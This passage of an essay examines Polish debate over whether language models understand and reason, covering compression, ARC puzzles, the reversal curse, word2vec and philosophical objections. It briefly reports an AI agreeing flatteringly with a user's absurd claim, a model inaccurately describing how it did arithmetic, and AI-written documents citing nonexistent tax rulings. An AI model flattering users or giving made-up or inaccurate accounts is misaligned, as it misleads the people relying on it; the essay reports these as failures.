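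The large saving came with Johannes Kepler, who reported in 1609 that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His best model with circles had missed some of Tycho Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. The ellipse removed the small epicycles and fitted the observations much better, so both the theory and the corrections became shorter.

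Kepler is therefore the better example of a discovery that compresses data. Copernicus is closer to a counterexample, because someone who compared his system with Ptolemy's in 1543 by the length of their descriptions would have found little difference and missed the idea that Kepler later built on.

### How efficiently a system learns

A compression score measures how well a system predicts, regardless of how much training it needed. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can train a system to almost any skill with enough data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, if two students get the same mark, the one who needed fewer lessons is more intelligent.

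Chollet's ARC puzzles test this kind of learning. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. CompressARC, a program built by Isaac Liao and a colleague, attempts the puzzles by compression. For each puzzle, it trains a small network from scratch to find a short description of the example grids, then uses the network to fill in the missing answer. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competition, reports that CompressARC scored 20–34% on the first version of the test and about 4% on the harder second version.

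CompressARC had no other training data, so its successes show that compressing a few examples can reveal a rule. Chollet's definition and Dragan's are therefore compatible in principle. But CompressARC failed most of the puzzles, and it is not a language model. In the third version of the test, the player must discover a game's rules and goal by playing it. In mid-2026, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (ARC Prize, 2026) still described these games as easy for people and hard for AI.

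### People by the same measure

Neither Zalewski nor the summit's organisers report that Dragan directly compared language models with human thinking. But if compression and analogy measure intelligence, they should measure it in people too.

The evidence on compression poses a problem for Dragan's claim. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani, Liron Soffer, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared how people and language models group things into categories such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings broadly matched people's and were more compact. But people also treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and the models captured such distinctions poorly. People seem to keep detail that a better compressor would discard, perhaps in case they need it later.

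People are also worse at finding non-obvious analogies than Dragan's definition might suggest. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had students read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army among several roads. They then asked the students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue on its way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most students found it when they were told that the story might help, but only a minority did without the hint.

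Language models find some analogies too. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 did at least as well as college students on most of the tests. In one, they had to change "i j k l" in the way that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) then gave people and GPT models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. People did nearly as well as before, while the models did much worse, as one would expect if they relied on familiar sequences. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve the problems when it was allowed to write and run code. These models are several generations old, and we can infer little from the dispute about the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

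People and models can both be confidently wrong about how they did something. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added by another method. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a similar error among shoppers in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned the position.

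The similarity does not extend to how machines and brains are built. Piotr Durka (2025), who works in the same physics faculty as Dragan, writes in *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* that comparing AI systems directly with the brain makes as much sense as calling aeroplanes artificial birds. The units in an artificial network differ only slightly from a crude 1943 model of the neuron, and engineers choose their formulas to make computing efficient, not to resemble biology. This is a good reason not to infer anything from the word "neural", but we can still compare abilities, since birds and aeroplanes both fly.

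The largest measurable difference between the models and people is the amount of data they learn from. According to a 2023 Slashdot report, *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone*, a person can read roughly a billion characters in a lifetime. At about four characters per token, Llama 3 trained on the equivalent of 60,000 lifetimes of reading. By Chollet's definition, this counts heavily against it, even allowing for what people learn from their senses and inherit through evolution.

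People also learn through their bodies. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and can check a belief about a cup by dropping it. A model trained only on text has just descriptions of such events, though many newer models also learn from images and sound. This difference matters more for some words than for others. People who have been blind from birth know that orange is more like red than like blue, and they must have learned this from language. But they can connect what they hear to a world they touch and move through.

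Lasting memory is the easiest difference to change. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so conversations don't change the network. To compensate, many chatbots save notes and add them to the text of later conversations. Fixed parameters are a design choice and not a limit of such networks, since tufazip keeps learning from everything it processes. Understanding in the moment also doesn't require lasting memory. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests.

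## How have Polish commentators and AI researchers answered?

The computer scientist Janusz Zalewski reviewed *Quo vAIdis* for PTI in December 2025. He nearly didn't open the book, because he had just seen Dragan on television making what he thought were pretentious statements to an interviewer who asked his questions "on his knees". Dragan also held the book up to the camera several times. Zalewski concluded that people who talk loudly, fast and with great confidence are not always right.

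The book won him over within a few pages. He has read many books on AI and writes that none explains it as precisely. The second part, which starts with simple neural networks and works up to the transformer, especially impressed him. His main complaint is that Dragan gives no references. He says he would immediately send away a student who brought him a draft without them, whatever its content.

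Zalewski does not dispute that the models are intelligent. Dragan's manner in the broadcast irritates him, but that has no bearing on what the models can do. According to Zalewski, Dragan uses experiments to argue that an AI system is only as good as its ability to recognise analogies. The missing references matter more than Dragan's manner, because without them readers can't check whether the problems in those experiments were new to the model.

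In 2024, a user called Dziwen posted extracts from a Guardian article on the Polish forum Hejto under the title *Dlaczego problem Toma Cruise'a oznacza, że AI jest 'skazane na porażkę'* ("Why the Tom Cruise problem means AI is 'doomed to fail'"), and complained that Dragan in particular had been spreading visions of AI with the intelligence of an eight-year-old. This is Dziwen's paraphrase, and Dragan may have put it differently. Dziwen admits to being no specialist, so the comment is only an example of popular doubt, but the failure described in the article is real.

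### Tom Cruise's mother

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, but when they gave it the parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They also trained smaller models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

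The cause is how the models are trained. Training on a sentence that begins "Tom Cruise's mother is" adjusts the network to continue with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The network is trained to go from her name to his only if some text mentions her first, and few texts do.

The Guardian article offers two explanations. One is that the model has learned links between words but not the relationship between the people. The other is that human recall is also easier in one direction. For example, it is hard to list all fifty US states but easy to name the country when shown the list.

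The two explanations predict different results when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues point out that a model can work out that B is A when it has just read "A is B". GPT-4 therefore had a functional understanding of "mother of" but could not retrieve the fact from its parameters in the direction it had not been trained on. Dragan could fairly call this a failure of memory, but it shows that the network does not store families as a family tree, which can be read in both directions.

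The Tom Cruise question is no longer a good test of whether the weakness persists, because so many articles about the study now contain the missing sentence. A fair test would need obscure people and a model without web search. Developers can reduce the problem by also training models on text with the word order reversed. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues found that models trained this way did far better on such questions. But a model will probably still have trouble if it is trained only on ordinary text and the fact appears there in only one order.

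Another user in the Hejto thread wrote that language models would not win a mathematical olympiad, whatever the companies advertised. The gold-medal scores of July 2025 proved this prediction wrong.

### Expertise and the word "intelligence"

Other Polish objections come from academics writing about AI in general. They do not mention Dragan, so their arguments are relevant to his claim but are not replies to him.

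Some of these objections concern who is qualified to speak. In *Na marginesie dyskusji o sztucznej inteligencji*, Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz (2023) complain about famous scholars who speak confidently about AI but have never built an AI system. Under the heading "Weeds to pull out", they list Stephen Hawking, who warned that AI threatened humanity, and Roger Penrose, who argued in 1989 that AI was impossible. Elsewhere, Tadeusiewicz (2023), a pioneer of neural networks in Poland, is ruder about people who play with ChatGPT, record a dialogue or two and then present themselves as experts.

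The complaint would probably extend to Dragan, who is also a physicist and whose profiles mention no research on AI. It is a good reason not to take his word for what goes on inside a model, but it matters less for his claim that models solve new problems, since AI researchers have tested that themselves. It also doesn't favour either side of the debate, because Penrose was as far outside his field as Dragan and reached the opposite conclusion.

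Iszkowski and Tadeusiewicz also dislike the term "artificial intelligence" and would have preferred "electronic intelligence". They recall that people once called computers "electronic brains", and they are glad that people stopped. This is a dispute about words, and the dictionary definition they quote gives their side little support. It defines intelligence as the ability to understand, to learn and to use one's knowledge and skills in new situations. Dragan could accept that definition unchanged, at least if "understand" has its functional sense.

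They also claim that AI systems are stochastic parrots because the systems "thoughtlessly repeat" fragments of text from their data. This is cruder than Bender's original argument, which allows for new sentences. The models' success on unseen problems refutes the cruder claim. They regret that there is no equivalent of IQ for machines. Dragan's proposal to measure intelligence by compression would fill that gap, though not very well.

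### Computers that only calculate

Piecuch (2024), in *Komputery nie myślą* ("Computers do not think"), argues that a conversation with an AI system, however fascinating, is only the result of complicated logical and mathematical operations. In Piecuch's view, improvements will make the systems more efficient but will not change how they work, so computers will still calculate rather than think.

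The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if calculation can never amount to thinking, and Piecuch does not show that. One could equally say that neurons only move ions across membranes, but that wouldn't show that people don't think.

One of Piecuch's own examples supports Dragan's claim. In 2013 a team at Google led by Tomas Mikolov published word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that a program can do arithmetic with words. In a toy version with two numbers per word, the first could stand for sex and the second for being a sibling. "Man" would be (1, 0), "woman" (−1, 0) and "brother" (1, 1). Subtracting "man" from "brother" and adding "woman" gives (−1, 1), which is "sister".

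Real systems typically use 100 to 300 numbers per word, few with such a clear meaning. The program picks the word closest to the result, usually after ruling out the three input words, so the method is less exact than the toy version suggests. Still, it completes the analogy "man is to brother as woman is to sister" using only addition and subtraction. If analogies let models handle unfamiliar problems, as Dragan argues, then the fact that models only calculate doesn't count against his claim.

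Much of the remaining disagreement depends on the definition of intelligence. Piecuch quotes David Fontana's definition, the ability to see relationships and use them to solve problems, which is close to Dragan's. But he compares AI with a definition by the psychologist Jan Strelau that refers to a person's inner conditions and to "typically human" cognitive processes, so no machine could meet that definition, whatever it did.

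Piecuch also lists things that AI lacks. Consciousness, emotions and empathy belong to conscious understanding, which Dragan does not claim for the models in the statements quoted from him. Other items are factual claims, and some quickly became outdated. Piecuch says that models miss context, jokes and irony, but he limits this criticism to GPT-3 and earlier versions. He also writes that AI will not produce any scientific idea. The mathematical proofs of 2026 contradict this, but Epoch AI found that models mostly reuse existing ideas in its research tasks, which suggests he had noticed a real weakness.

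### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Dragan's colleague Durka makes a factual objection to claims about functional understanding. Journalists report that AI has reached the level of an eight-year-old or a doctoral student because it passed a test, but he points out that the internet is full of tests and their answers. He thinks the models resemble a student who has read a collection of solved problems without trying to solve any, because the models' scores dropped when researchers changed the names or numbers in standard problems.

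Durka submitted his essay in February 2025, five months before AI systems solved new Olympiad problems. His objection to the evidence available then was good, but Dragan can answer it with later results.

In another of Durka's examples, changing a single pixel in an X-ray of a healthy lung can make a network classify it as pneumonia. A radiologist draws on training, experience and an understanding of what an X-ray is, while the network uses only statistical differences between groups of pixels. Those differences are enough in most cases, so the network can score well without any internal model of a lung.

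The networks in this example classify images and do not generate language, and someone has to search for the pixel that fools them. But the example shows why Dragan's claim about analogies needs evidence from inside the models, such as Anthropic's tracing of the steps a model takes to get from Dallas to Austin.

Biecek (2026), in *Czterej jeźdźcy AI-pokalipsy* ("The four horsemen of the AI-pocalypse"), looks at failures outside the laboratory. He held a vote on the worst AI blunders of 2025, and one of the top two was Polish. The company Exdrog bid 15.5 million złoty for a road maintenance contract in Małopolska. The price was so low that the authorities asked for an explanation, and the company sent 280 pages written by AI. A competitor checked the tax rulings cited in them and found that some did not exist. The National Appeals Chamber excluded Exdrog from the tender.

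Biecek prefers "confabulation" to the usual term "hallucination", because a model perceives nothing. In psychology, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with invented details and believing them. He also puns on the Polish word *pojęcie*, which means both "clue" and "concept", writing that models have no clue they are making things up and literally have no concepts.

The invented rulings are a failure of functional understanding, since an adviser who knew what a tax ruling was for would not make one up. Whether models have concepts is a question about their internal structure, and the evidence on that is against Biecek. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, but that features for familiar names switch this default off. It named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for "Michael Batkin", an invented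 name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. It thus had an internal signal for whether a name was familiar, and a false signal could make it confabulate.

Biecek also warns against judging a model by how pleasant it is to talk to. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. This makes an agreeable conversation poor evidence that a model understands anything. When the American YouTuber Eddy Burback told ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby in the world in 1996, it praised the achievement and asked for details.

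Biecek does not side with the sceptics, though. He was responding to articles by Piotr Sankowski, whom he calls rather an enthusiast, and Jerzy Marcinkowski, whom he calls rather a sceptic. He agreed with both that nobody knows what AI will be able to do. The Perspektywy summit's organisers attribute a similar view to Dragan, that people have built systems they don't understand.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the Swedish grandfather

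Piórkowski and Gajer (2025) wrote in *AI is coming, czyli swobodne rozważania nad sztuczną inteligencją*, submitted in August 2025, that there was "currently absolutely no chance" of any AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. They added that nobody in their right mind would say that an AI program could already solve any of these problems.

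The wording is categorical but applies only to systems that existed at the time. Piórkowski and Gajer left open how many more waves of enthusiasm would have to pass before AI was ready for such problems. They also thought another disappointment was coming.

Fifteen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven, in September. The literal claim still holds, but no further wave of enthusiasm had to pass first. Dragan's optimism about functional understanding proved more accurate,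 at least in mathematics.

Piórkowski and Gajer might have been more cautious, given the history they recount. They write that researchers in the early 2000s generally concluded that neural networks were unsuitable for processing language. Deep networks later made ChatGPT and the translation program DeepL possible.

They nevertheless make a similar prediction about translation. The Polish word *dziadek* means a grandfather on either side of the family, but Swedish has *morfar* for a mother's father and *farfar* for a father's father. DeepL translated "grandfather on our mother's side" into a Swedish phrase that literally means "our father's father on our mother's side". They infer from such errors that a program will always choose between the two words arbitrarily and be right half the time, and that machine learning is certainly not enough to solve the problem.

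DeepL ignored an obvious clue, but that doesn't show that every trained network must. A language model receives the earlier text along with the sentence it has to translate, so a clue from several pages back can affect its choice. Anyone who knows Swedish can test this in a few minutes.

### Copying hieroglyphs

*Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) raises an objection that no proof or translation could answer. Krzanowski, a philosopher in Kraków, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but he means nothing by the result, even if an Egyptologist finds a message in it. Consciousness and purpose are therefore not enough for meaning. The copier would also need beliefs about what the signs describe that could be right or wrong from his own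 point of view and that he could correct.

Krzanowski argues that language models lack this too, because training only optimises probabilities, without reference to truth. Some reply that models inherit meaning from the human text they learn from. He answers that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write nonsense just as fluently and could not tell the difference. Functionalists hold that a system organised in the right way would have real beliefs, whatever it was made of. Krzanowski accepts that this is logically possible, but says that current models have no mechanism for it and that greater complexity alone would not supply one.

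The thought experiment shows that a conscious machine would not automatically understand what it says. It is less convincing as a comparison with language models, because the copier can only copy. If he could also answer new questions in hieroglyphs and correct a scribe's mistake about the flooding of the Nile, it would be much harder to claim that the signs meant nothing to him. The nonsense example has a similar weakness. It shows that fluency is weak evidence of understanding, but a model trained on nonsense could not solve an unseen mathematics problem. Models that can solve one must have learned more than fluency from meaningful text.

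Krzanowski could reply that solving problems is still only following a procedure. His requirement matches none of the three senses of "understand". An internal model would not satisfy it, and the copier example shows that consciousness would not either. So Dragan can accept the whole argument and still hold that models solve new problems by finding analogies. The two disagree only if "real intelligence" requires meaning in Krzanowski's sense, which is mostly a question of how to use the term.

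There is a substantive disagreement, not just a verbal one, over whether training could ever give a system standards of its own. Models trained on problems with checkable answers often go back and correct their own working. Krzanowski would say that the standard still belongs to the engineers who wrote the program that checks the answers. But children also get their first standards of right and wrong answers from parents and teachers, so knowing where a standard came from isn't enough to tell whose it is.
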